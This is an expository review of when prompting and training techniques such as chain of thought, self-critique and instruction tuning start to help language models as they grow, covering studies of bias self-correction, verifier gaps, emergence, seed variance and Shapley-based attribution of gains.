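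One of their tests, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), has questions that invite a stereotype. One describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The researchers asked each question in three ways: alone, with a request to avoid stereotypes, and with the request plus a chain of thought about how to follow it. In the 175B model, the request reduced the bias score by about 43%, and adding the chain of thought brought the total reduction to about 84%.

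However, BBQ is a poor guide to where the threshold lies, because models below 22B parameters had bias scores close to zero even without a request to be fair, which left almost nothing to correct. A test of law school admissions has the same problem below 52B parameters, where the models treated Black and white applicants about equally with or without the request.

A third test gives better evidence. The models filled in a missing pronoun in sentences like one about a nurse whose shift was ending. Without a request to avoid stereotypes, their use of "her" correlated at about 0.6 with the share of women in each occupation, at every model size. Adding the request weakened this correlation only in models with at least 22B parameters.

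None of these tests uses the full cycle of answer, critique and revision. The models received the request before they answered, so the results mainly reflect whether they could follow an instruction and knew what a stereotype is, the two abilities Ganguli and colleagues credit for the result. Both abilities also depend on training. On BBQ, more training on human feedback reduced the 175B model's bias, especially when the prompt included the request.

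A year later, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) found a lower threshold of 3.8B parameters in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*. They ran the pronoun test and parts of BBQ on models of 355M to 70B parameters. The request improved the answers of every model from 3.8B up. It made a 1B model's answers worse, and the two smallest models could not answer in the required format.

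The 3.8B model was Microsoft's Phi-3, which outperformed all three Llama 2 models on BBQ, including one with 70B parameters. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Phi-3's safety training. The study shows that 22B parameters aren't necessary, but it doesn't establish 3.8B as the minimum, because the models below that size came from other families and were older or trained differently. Size still helped in one respect, since only the 70B model gained from a chain of thought on every test.

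When the researchers instead asked for a biased answer, the 7B and 70B Llama models gave more biased answers on every test. What the 2023 study called moral self-correction may therefore be closer to following instructions than to a model evaluating its own output.

### Finding errors and fixing them

A small model can fail at self-correction because it doesn't notice its errors or because it can't repair them. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) separated these problems in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*. They tested Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, and in some runs they used an answer key to tell the model which of its answers were wrong. In the formula, this sets d to 1 and e to 0, so any remaining weakness is in the repair.

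Guided only by a prompt, Gemma corrected 2.1% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and LLaMA corrected 4.0%. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, Gemma corrected 22.4%, slightly less than the 25% expected from picking one of the other four options at random.

The researchers then trained each model to correct errors without help from a larger one. The model answered each training question ten times. It was then shown one of its wrong solutions and one of its correct ones, and wrote a step-by-step critique of the wrong one. The researchers kept a critique only if it led the same model to the right answer, which left 4,623 of Gemma's 52,669 critiques on GSM8K. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to write such critiques and corrections without seeing a correct solution.

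After this training, Gemma repaired 17.4% of its wrong GSM8K answers and LLaMA repaired 14.0%. The table shows the trained models' accuracy after one revision, for each method of choosing which answers to revise. MATH here is a set of 181 easy problems, and QASC is a set of science questions.

| | First answer | Model's own verifier | GPT-4 | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 36.3 | 36.7 | 42.5 | 47.4 |
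| Gemma-7B, MATH | 27.1 | 27.1 | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-7B, QASC | 65.0 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 77.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, MATH | 23.8 | 23.8 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, QASC | 65.9 | 65.6 | 68.1 | 78.0 |

The models learned to repair errors, but their inability to find them still limited their performance. Each model's own verifier was a copy of the model fine-tuned to predict whether an answer was right, and the cutoff for revising an answer was chosen to give the highest accuracy on practice questions. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma's verifier was so unreliable that the best cutoff had the model revise only 0.6% of its answers, although 32.8% were wrong.

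A larger critic can do worse than a smaller one. In another run, LLaMA started at 42.7% on GSM8K after extra training. Its own verifier left the score almost unchanged at 42.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered it to 31.5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the better verifier by F1, a common measure of how accurately a classifier finds the cases it is looking for. But its false alarms must have led LLaMA to spoil many correct answers, and F1 does not account for how often a model can repair an error or spoil a right answer.

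A model can fail to correct its answers even when its critiques of them are almost perfect. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models answer BBQ questions, check their answers and answer again. A 1.8B model from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family did not improve, even though its critiques were close to 100% accurate. Giving it the correct critiques did not help either.

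Two 7B models, Vicuna and Llama 2, improved on most kinds of bias with a method that includes a real self-critique step, which is further evidence against a threshold at 22B. Vicuna improved more on the kinds of bias that it judged more accurately. It benefited from up to three rounds of revision when the critiques were correct, but its answers started to get worse after about one round when it used its own critiques.

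Wang and colleagues also model self-correction mathematically, treating earlier answers and their critiques as scored examples in a prompt, from which the model must produce a better answer. They prove that a transformer can do this by ranking the answers and moving towards the better ones, and their construction uses N − 1 layers to rank N answers. In experiments with artificial data, a 5-layer network did much worse than deeper ones, and the benefit of extra layers levelled off after 15.

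The researchers connect this to the 1.8B model's failure, but the connection is loose. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. One layer is enough for two answers, so the theorem doesn't explain why a full language model with many layers cannot revise a single answer.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the critic without any revision in *Mind the Gap*. They had a base model answer each question 128 times and grade every answer, then kept only the answers it graded highly. The generation-verification gap is

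gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers.

A positive gap means the model's grades contain information about which answers are right. Developers can use that information by fine-tuning the model on the answers it kept.

Some of the models trained with the least compute, including Qwen1.5-0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had a zero or negative gap under nearly all grading methods. These models still answered some questions correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum ability to reason and follow instructions before it can improve itself.

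Above that level, the trend depends on the measure. The table gives the gap in percentage points for four Qwen2 models, with the cutoffs that worked best.

| How the model grades an answer | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives to "correct" | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Right or wrong, after reasoning | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Score out of 10, after reasoning | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

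The gap doesn't grow steadily with size, and with the first method the largest model has the smallest gap. Across all the model families, the researchers found no clear relation between the gap and training compute. They also measured a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the share of answers that were wrong. When models gave a score after reasoning, the relative gap rose steadily with training compute, roughly with its logarithm.

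Suppose that self-critique raises one model's accuracy from 40% to 46% and a larger model's from 90% to 92%. The larger model gains fewer points (2 rather than 6), but self-critique removes a larger share of its errors (20% rather than 10%). Whether self-critique "improves with scale" here depends on which measure is used. A user who wants more right answers cares about the points gained, while the share of errors removed is a better measure of the critic's quality if the questions are equally hard.

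Swapping critics between models helps to explain the pattern. Larger critics produced a larger gap when the researchers kept the answering model fixed. When they kept the critic fixed, larger answering models produced a smaller gap, because their errors were harder to detect. When a model grades itself, the critic and the answering model grow together, so the two effects partly cancel.

Some tasks left almost no room for improvement at any model size. On factual questions, a model that doesn't know the fact has little to check its answer against. On Natural Questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model in the Qwen2 family, even though accuracy rose from 14% for the 1.5B model to 41% for the 72B model.

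Sudoku produced the opposite pattern. Checking a completed grid is much easier than solving one, so even small models might be expected to benefit. On small 4 × 4 puzzles, Qwen2 models of 0.5B to 7B parameters had gaps of about zero. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, so about a quarter of the answers it kept were right. The researchers suspect that most models had seen examples of mathematics being checked in pretraining but few or none of Sudoku, which left the smaller ones to work out the procedure for themselves. (Thresholds that differ this much between tasks are a subject of the next section.)

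Larger models did not keep improving for longer, either. When Song and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models of 7B to 72B parameters on answers that each model had approved, the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

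### Outside feedback and training

Huang and co-authors argued in 2023 that even the largest models of the time could not self-correct, which suggests that scale alone was not enough. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the study, models failed to correct their reasoning effectively unless outside feedback told them the correct answer. Earlier successes had often relied on such feedback, which supplies the hardest part of the task. If a model revises only when an answer key reports an error, it can never replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

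This objection is compatible with the small gains that Luo and colleagues found in the same year, since discarding a few votes is much easier for a critic than deciding whether to replace an answer. But it is evidence against the idea that self-critique starts to work once a model is large enough, because the 2023 models were large and still could not reliably critique their own reasoning.

Since then, developers have changed how models learn to check their work. In the 2024 experiments with Gemma and LLaMA, they trained the models directly on examples of repair. Reinforcement learning for reasoning can strengthen checking without examples of it, by rewarding correct final answers, as happened with Mistral-Small-24B.

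The formula for self-correction suggests when this will work. In the illustrations, the weak model is right 50% of the time without checking and 43% of the time with it, so rewards for correct answers would teach it to stop checking. The strong model is right 68% of the time when it checks, so the same rewards would teach it to check more often. Training can also improve the rates in the formula, because the model earns the reward when it repairs an error and loses it when it spoils a right answer.

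By 2025 and 2026, reasoning models were doing much of this checking in their chain of thought before answering. They can do this without outside feedback at that moment, an ability Huang and co-authors found lacking in 2023, but developers still supply feedback during training.

### Judging work that has no answer key

This kind of training is harder to apply to work that a program can't grade, and current models still judge such work poorly. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

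The follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, and none met the standard for employees. The models tended to rely on their first attempts in research tasks, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. In terms of the formula, they flagged too few of their own faults, so even good revision would have corrected little.

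Current models have trouble judging the quality of research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

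With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score 5 points above or below 50%, so the results don't establish that newer models are worse. They also give no sign that general progress in 2026 improved this kind of judgement. A critic at chance flags good and bad proposals equally often, so a model that used those flags to revise its research plans couldn't reliably tell whether it was improving them.

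## What the size threshold measures

Chain of thought, in-context learning, reinforcement learning and self-critique all build on skills the model already has. If those skills are weak, the technique helps little but still has its drawbacks.

| Technique | What the model must already do | What happens if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Get most single steps right | Errors add up, and some answers never finish |
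| In-context learning | Follow the prompt's format and link inputs to labels | The examples distract it |
| Reinforcement learning | Solve some training problems by sound steps | It gets no useful reward, or learns bad habits |
| Self-critique | Tell right answers from wrong ones and repair the wrong ones | It spoils right answers |

Let q be the model's level of the skill in the middle column. Then

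gain = benefit(q) − cost(q),

and the technique starts to help at some level q*. In the earlier illustration with five-step problems, q* was about 55% reliability per step. The number of parameters doesn't appear in this condition. A size threshold n* is the size at which one model family reaches the required skill, so q(n*) = q*. If better training data raises the skill at every size, n* falls even though q* stays the same.

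The required skill also differs between tasks, so a single model can be above the threshold for one and below it for another. In the 2022 experiments by Wei and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting lowered PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by 0.8 points, but raised its score on a test of whether sentences about sports are plausible from 55.1% to 75.2%. One such sentence has a soccer player catching a pass in an American football game. To judge it, the model needs only to recall the player's sport and the event's sport and compare them. PaLM 8B could evidently do that more reliably than several steps of arithmetic.

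A model can even lose its abilities while keeping all its parameters. Berti and colleagues describe experiments on LLaMA models of 7B to 65B parameters in which researchers stored each parameter less precisely. With 4 bits per parameter, the models kept most of their ability to learn from context, reason in steps and follow instructions. With 2 bits, their accuracy often fell almost to chance.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

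If parameter count is only a stand-in for skill, a more direct measure of what a model has learned should predict its abilities better. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested one such measure, pretraining loss, which also predicted the results of reinforcement learning in the chess study. They trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. Three models, with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and were tested about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28, with 300M to 6B parameters, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

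Models with the same loss scored about the same on all 12 tasks, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese examination set C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% (e<sup>−2.2</sup>).

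The 6B models show that parameter count doesn't determine which side of this line a model is on. Those trained on up to 500 billion tokens stayed close to chance on the four harder tasks. The one trained on 3 trillion tokens started to improve when its loss reached about 2.2.

These results also help explain why size thresholds move so much. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters:

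L(N) = L<sub>∞</sub> + (N<sub>0</sub> / N)<sup>α</sup>.

Here L<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that larger models approach, and N<sub>0</sub> and α are constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls to η, the size threshold is

N* = N<sub>0</sub> × (η − L<sub>∞</sub>)<sup>−1/α</sup>.

Suppose η is 2.2, α is 0.1 and the floor is 1.9. If more training text lowers the floor to 1.8, every model's loss falls by only 0.1, but the size threshold becomes about 18 times smaller. Loss falls slowly as models grow, so a modest improvement in training can lower loss as much as a very large increase in parameters.

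Du and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompts for GSM8K and did not compare them with ordinary prompts. Their threshold of 2.2 is therefore the loss at which models start to solve these problems, which may not be the loss at which worked steps start to help. The threshold also applies only to their text and tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in another model family could correspond to a different level of skill.

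Loss can also fail to reflect the skill that matters, because it averages over all kinds of text. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Elhady and co-authors continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. For each language, they trained one version on only the new language and another on a mix that included 20% English. The two versions predicted text in the new language almost equally well, yet their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. Within 2,000 training steps, the version without English had lost nearly all its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, while the other kept over 94% of it. Testing in-context learning directly is therefore a safer way to predict whether few-shot prompting will work than relying on loss or size.

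### How the instruction-tuning threshold moved

In the 2021 experiments, instruction tuning hurt LaMDA models with 8B parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have filled these models' capacity.

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reported success with an 11B model. It started from Google's T5, an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. T5 had also learned mainly by filling in missing pieces of text, whereas LaMDA learned by predicting the next token. After fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as prompts, the model improved on all 11 datasets from task types it had not trained on. On 9 of them it matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger.

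This result doesn't contradict the LaMDA experiments, which didn't test any size between 8B and 68B. A LaMDA model with 11B parameters might have benefited too.

*The Flan Collection* (2023) gives better evidence that much smaller models can benefit. It covers five sizes of T5, from about 80M to 11B parameters, fine-tuned on between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks. Performance on unseen tasks generally improved as the number of training tasks grew into the hundreds. Only the smallest model peaked before the full set, and the next smallest, with about 250M parameters, was still improving when trained on all the tasks. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of an 8B model, 1,800 should have exceeded the capacity of a 250M model, so limited capacity is probably not the general explanation for the harm in LaMDA.

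The comparison is between models tuned on many tasks and models tuned on few, so it doesn't directly measure the gain over no tuning. T5 and LaMDA also differ in architecture, pretraining, and the tasks and prompts used for tuning. Nobody varied these one at a time, so we can't tell from these studies which difference moved the threshold.

### Thresholds and all-or-nothing scoring

The best-known objection to size thresholds is that the scoring can create them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a model family can improve smoothly while its test scores jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One rule gives a point only if the whole answer matches the correct one exactly, and the other gives a point only if the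 multiple-choice option the model rates most probable is correct.

Their argument rests on a calculation. Suppose an answer has five tokens, the model's average loss on each is ℓ, and errors are independent. The model then gets each token right with probability e<sup>−ℓ</sup> and the whole answer with probability e<sup>−5ℓ</sup>. The table uses an assumed ℓ of 1.6 for a 1B model, halving with each tenfold increase in parameters.

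| Parameters | Each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10B | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 100B | 67% | 1.6 | 13.5% |
| 1,000B | 82% | 0.9 | 36.8% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as models grow, but when scoring requires an exact match, the ability seems to appear somewhere between 10B and 100B parameters. On a 100-question test, the 1B model would almost certainly score zero.

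Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right. In the survey that defined emergence, Wei and colleagues had already reported that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in models whose scores were still near chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks.

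Later work limits the objection without removing it. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave the correct option, and performance still stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. It improved before the loss reached 2.2 but never fell below 0.75, the score for giving each of four options 25% on every question. The smooth early improvement came from models spreading probability more evenly across the options while still guessing.

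Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can also mislead. If a model answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. In the 2026 revision of their survey, they also cite Gu and co-authors, who studied how models memorise facts from a small dataset mixed into web text. Gu and co-authors found sharp transitions with model size even in the loss, which involves no all-or-nothing scoring.

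The same revision reports a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks across two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models. This is weaker evidence against thresholds than it appears, because the average over thousands of models would rise gradually even if each family improved abruptly at a different size. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

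Schaeffer and colleagues limit their claim to sharp and unpredictable changes with scale, but a technique can have a size threshold even if its gain grows gradually, because all-or-nothing scoring can easily hide a small gain. In the example above, a technique that reduced the loss per token by a quarter at every size would add 0.2 points at 1B and 8.8 points at 100B, and a researcher would probably conclude that it did nothing for the small model.

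But exact matching can't explain why a technique lowers a small model's score. On any one question, a model that becomes more likely to get each token right also becomes more likely to get the whole answer right, so exact matching can make a gain look smaller but can't turn it into a loss. The drop must have another cause, such as worse answers, answers that the scoring program can't read, or chance.

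### Differences between training runs

Training results depend partly on chance, because training starts from random parameters and uses the training examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Developers usually train one large model of each size, so a published threshold is typically based on a single run per size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size that differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

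Models still needed a minimum size to learn to handle longer sums. Those with a single layer never did, however wide they were, and the first successes came at three layers. But most models succeeded only at considerably larger sizes, so an experiment with one run per size could easily overestimate the threshold. The two groups also remained when a continuous measure of error replaced exact matching, so the scoring did not create them.

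Pretraining a language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the 0.5B models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other scoring at least 25%, the score for guessing. Those near 0% had failed to learn to answer with one of the options. All the 1.5B models scored around 25% or higher. All the 0.5B models did too when the mixture was more than 20% MMLU, so extra examples had the same effect as extra parameters.

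In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of variation in complete pretraining runs. They used the open Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten did at 160M and at 410M. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

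The skill appeared when certain attention heads learned to find the earlier copy of the sequence, much as induction heads do. Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after this point and imposed them on the same model from just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model had the same number of parameters but lacked a specific skill. The tests used single prompts and very small models, so they don't establish how much luck affects a model with 8B or 62B parameters.

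If luck does matter at those sizes, published thresholds are less certain, because developers testing the same technique at the same sizes could report different results. Suppose that 30% of training runs at 1B parameters produce a model that can benefit from a technique, and 80% at 8B do. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 56% chance of finding that only the 8B model benefits, a 24% chance of finding that both do, a 14% chance that neither does, and a 6% chance that only the 1B model does.

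### Sampling error in small models' scores

Small models solve so few problems that a handful of lucky answers can change the result. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. PaLM 8B's scores of 4.9% with an ordinary prompt and 4.1% with a chain of thought correspond to about 65 and 54 correct answers, a difference of 11. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

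√(0.049 × 0.951 / 1,319 + 0.041 × 0.959 / 1,319) ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

The drop is also 0.8 points, well within sampling error. The error estimate is rough because both prompts used the same questions, and the uncertainty would be smaller if the model mostly solved the same ones each time. Still, PaLM 8B improved on the other four mathematics sets, so there is no good reason to think chain-of-thought prompting made it worse at mathematics in general.

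The evidence of harm is much stronger for the smaller LaMDA and GPT-3 models. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered LaMDA 422M's score on GSM8K from 2.6% to 0.4%, a drop of more than four standard errors. Wei and colleagues tested three LaMDA models of 8B parameters or less and three GPT-3 models of 6.7B or less on five sets of mathematics problems, and chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same models and many of the same prompts, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

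The largest drop was on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, where LaMDA 422M fell from 23.5% to 8.3%. Even with only 100 test questions, the standard error would be about 5 points, so a 15-point drop is too large to be noise. It is also too large to come from weak reasoning alone, because picking options at random would score 20%.

Unreadable answers probably account for part of this drop, since small models' chains of thought often ended without an answer the scoring program could mark. If LaMDA 422M was guessing whenever it chose an option, a score of 8.3% would mean that only about 42% of its outputs contained a readable answer. Its score without a chain of thought was already close to guessing, so adding one may have barely reduced its skill at algebra. Most of the drop would then come from missing answers, and developers can train a model to finish with an answer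 without adding parameters.

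## Dividing a gain between technique and size

A size threshold shows where a technique starts to help, but not how much of the gain above it is due to the technique. PaLM's scores on GSM8K are a good test case because Wei and colleagues used the same eight worked examples at every model size. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | Ordinary prompt | Chain of thought | Added by the technique |
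|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| Added by size | +13.0 | +52.8 | |

Switching to the larger model and changing the prompt together add 52.0 points. If a developer switches models first, size adds 13.0 points and the technique then adds 39.0, or 75% of the total. If the developer changes the prompt first, the technique lowers the score by 0.8 points and size then adds 52.8, slightly more than the total gain.

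The two orders give different answers because the technique and size interact. If g(n) is again the technique's gain at size n,

interaction = g(large) − g(small).

Here that is 39.0 − (−0.8) = 39.8 points, the extra gain that the technique brings in the large model. It is also the extra gain that size brings once the technique is in use (52.8 − 13.0), so the number alone is no reason to credit one over the other.

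If technique and size didn't interact, the order in which they were added wouldn't matter. PaLM comes close to this on ASDiv, another set of mathematics word problems. Worked steps raised the 8B model's score from 23.7% to 25.2% and the 540B model's from 72.1% to 73.9%. Depending on the order, the technique adds 1.5 or 1.8 points and size adds 48.4 or 48.7, so nearly all of the combined gain comes from size.

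### Averaging over the two orders

The Shapley value is a common way to divide a gain when the order matters. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for dividing what a group of players wins by cooperating. To calculate it, take every order in which the factors could be introduced, note how much each factor adds when its turn comes, and average these amounts. Two factors have only two possible orders, so on GSM8K:

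technique = (39.0 − 0.8) / 2 = 19.1 points

size = (13.0 + 52.8) / 2 = 32.9 points.

The technique accounts for 37% of the 52.0-point gain and size for 63%, if each is credited with what it adds on its own plus 19.9 points, which is half of their interaction.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two factors that always make the same difference get equal shares, and a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing. If the total is the sum of the results of two tests, each factor's share is the sum of its shares on those tests.

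These are sensible conditions for a fair division, but they don't measure anything about PaLM. A rule that gave the technique 70% of the interaction would fit the four scores equally well.

### Changing the starting point

The division changes considerably if PaLM 62B is the small model. It scored 9.6% with the ordinary prompt and 29.9% with a chain of thought.

| Small model | Total gain | Technique | Size | Technique's share |
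|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 52.0 | 19.10 | 32.90 | 37% |
| PaLM 62B | 47.3 | 29.65 | 17.65 | 63% |

The technique and the large model are the same in both rows, yet most of the credit moves from size to the technique. Averaging over the orders can't prevent this, because both orders start from the same small model. The technique's Shapley value is

[g(small) + g(large)] / 2.

Starting the comparison with the 62B model instead of the 8B model raises g(small) from −0.8 to 20.3, so more points are credited to the technique. Fewer are credited to size, which now increases by less. At one extreme, a comparison that starts with PaLM 540B gives the technique all the credit, because size never changes. At the other, starting with a model that solves nothing with either prompt gives the technique 19.5 of 56.9 points, or 34%.

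Even with a natural starting point, such as the smallest model in the family, the technique's share of the gain depends on how many steps the increase in size is divided into. LaMDA 422M scored 2.6% with the ordinary prompt, and LaMDA 137B scored 14.3% with a chain of thought. If the increase in size is a single step, the technique's share is the average of its gains at the two ends (−2.2 and +7.8 points), which is 2.8 points, or 24% of the total. But Wei and colleagues also tested three sizes in between, so a developer could introduce the technique at any of five sizes. Averaging its gains at all five reduces its share to 1.0 point, or 8%.

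The split also depends on the choice of ordinary prompt. The one used here already contained example questions with answers, so any benefit that large models got from those examples counts towards size. Some of that benefit would count towards prompting if the comparison used a prompt without examples.

### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Whether two factors interact can also depend on how the result is measured. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The effect of adding 10 km/h therefore depends on the starting speed if the result is measured in time, but not if it is measured in speed.

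Psychologists face this problem when they use test scores to study something they can't observe directly, such as memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered the case where researchers know only that a higher score always means more of the underlying quantity. An interaction in the scores must then also hold for the underlying quantity only if the lines on a graph cross, so that the direction of one factor's effect depends on the other factor.

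This is because changing the scale in this way can stretch or shrink the distance between two scores, but can't change which one is higher. If a technique lowers a small model's score and raises a large model's, it does so on every such scale, so the two effects can't be equal. If it raises both scores by different amounts, and the large model scores higher both with and without the technique, there is some scale on which the two gains are the same.

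PaLM's results include both patterns. The next table shows the effect of chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K in percentage points, in log-odds and as a ratio. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the share of problems solved, and they magnify differences near 0% and 100%. Comparing ratios is equivalent to comparing differences in the logarithm of the score.

| | Points | Log-odds | Ratio |
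|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | −0.8 | −0.19 | 0.84 |
| PaLM 62B | +20.3 | +1.39 | 3.11 |
| PaLM 540B | +39.0 | +1.80 | 3.18 |

Between 62B and 540B, the technique's gain almost doubles in points but grows by only about 30% in log-odds. Worked steps roughly triple the score at either size, and the larger model scores almost twice as high with either prompt, so when the gain is measured as a ratio, there is practically no interaction to divide between technique and size. This pattern can't hold for every model, because a score above 33.3% can't triple.

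Measuring gains in log-odds instead of percentage points can reverse the conclusion about which model benefits more. On a test of judging whether sentences about sports are plausible, worked steps raised PaLM 8B's score from 55.1% to 75.2% and PaLM 540B's from 80.5% to 95.4%. The small model gained more points (20.1 against 14.9), but the large one gained more in log-odds (1.61 against 0.90). The large model's errors also fell by about three quarters, while the small model's fell by less than half.

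Shapley shares also depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. With PaLM 8B as the starting point on GSM8K, the technique's share of the gain is 37% in percentage points but 25% in log-odds.

The best scale depends on the purpose. A user who wants as many correct answers as possible should measure the gain in points. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept describing an interaction in the scores themselves, but object to treating it as a fact about the process behind them. The gains of 20.3 and 39.0 points therefore don't establish that PaLM 540B is better than PaLM 62B at using written steps. Both models may benefit equally on some more fundamental scale, though Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single correct scale always exists.

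### Does chain of thought really reverse direction?

In the first table, the technique lowers the 8B model's score and raises the larger model's. If both effects are real, no rescaling of the scores can remove the interaction between technique and size. But the drop at 8B is within sampling error, so the true effect there could be a small gain. Loftus warned that measured averages can cross in this way when the true ones don't.

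Wagenmakers and colleagues add a category, "borderline nonremovable", for interactions in which one of the effects is zero. In theory such an interaction survives any change of measurement scale, but a researcher has to establish that the effect is exactly zero and not merely small. They chose the name partly to discourage strong claims based on a condition that is much too hard or too easy. GSM8K was much too hard for PaLM 8B, which solved about one problem in twenty.

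The order of the worked examples adds to the uncertainty. Wei and colleagues ran PaLM with only one order. When they shuffled the examples for LaMDA 137B, the standard deviation of its GSM8K score was 0.4 points, so the order could explain part of PaLM 8B's drop.

LaMDA provides much better evidence of a reversal. Its scores are averages over five orderings of the examples, and both the 422M model's drop in score and the 137B model's gain are far larger than sampling error. Because the effect changes direction between the two models, no rescaling of the scores can remove this interaction.

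The scores could have reversed because some of the small model's answers were missing, rather than because it reasoned worse. If a technique neither helps nor harms models below its size threshold, the interaction counts as borderline.

### Bricks, mortar and the analysis of variance

Biologists had a similar argument about how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to the environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) argued that the question has no answer when the causes interact. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show who contributed more.

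The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed this problem in a 1988 paper on apportioning causal responsibility, using Newtonian forces as a contrasting case in which each cause's contribution can be separated. Gravity and an electric field each give a charged particle a definite acceleration, and the total is their sum. Chain of thought doesn't contribute a definite number of points in this way, because the prompt gets the model to write out steps and the model's skill determines whether those steps are right.

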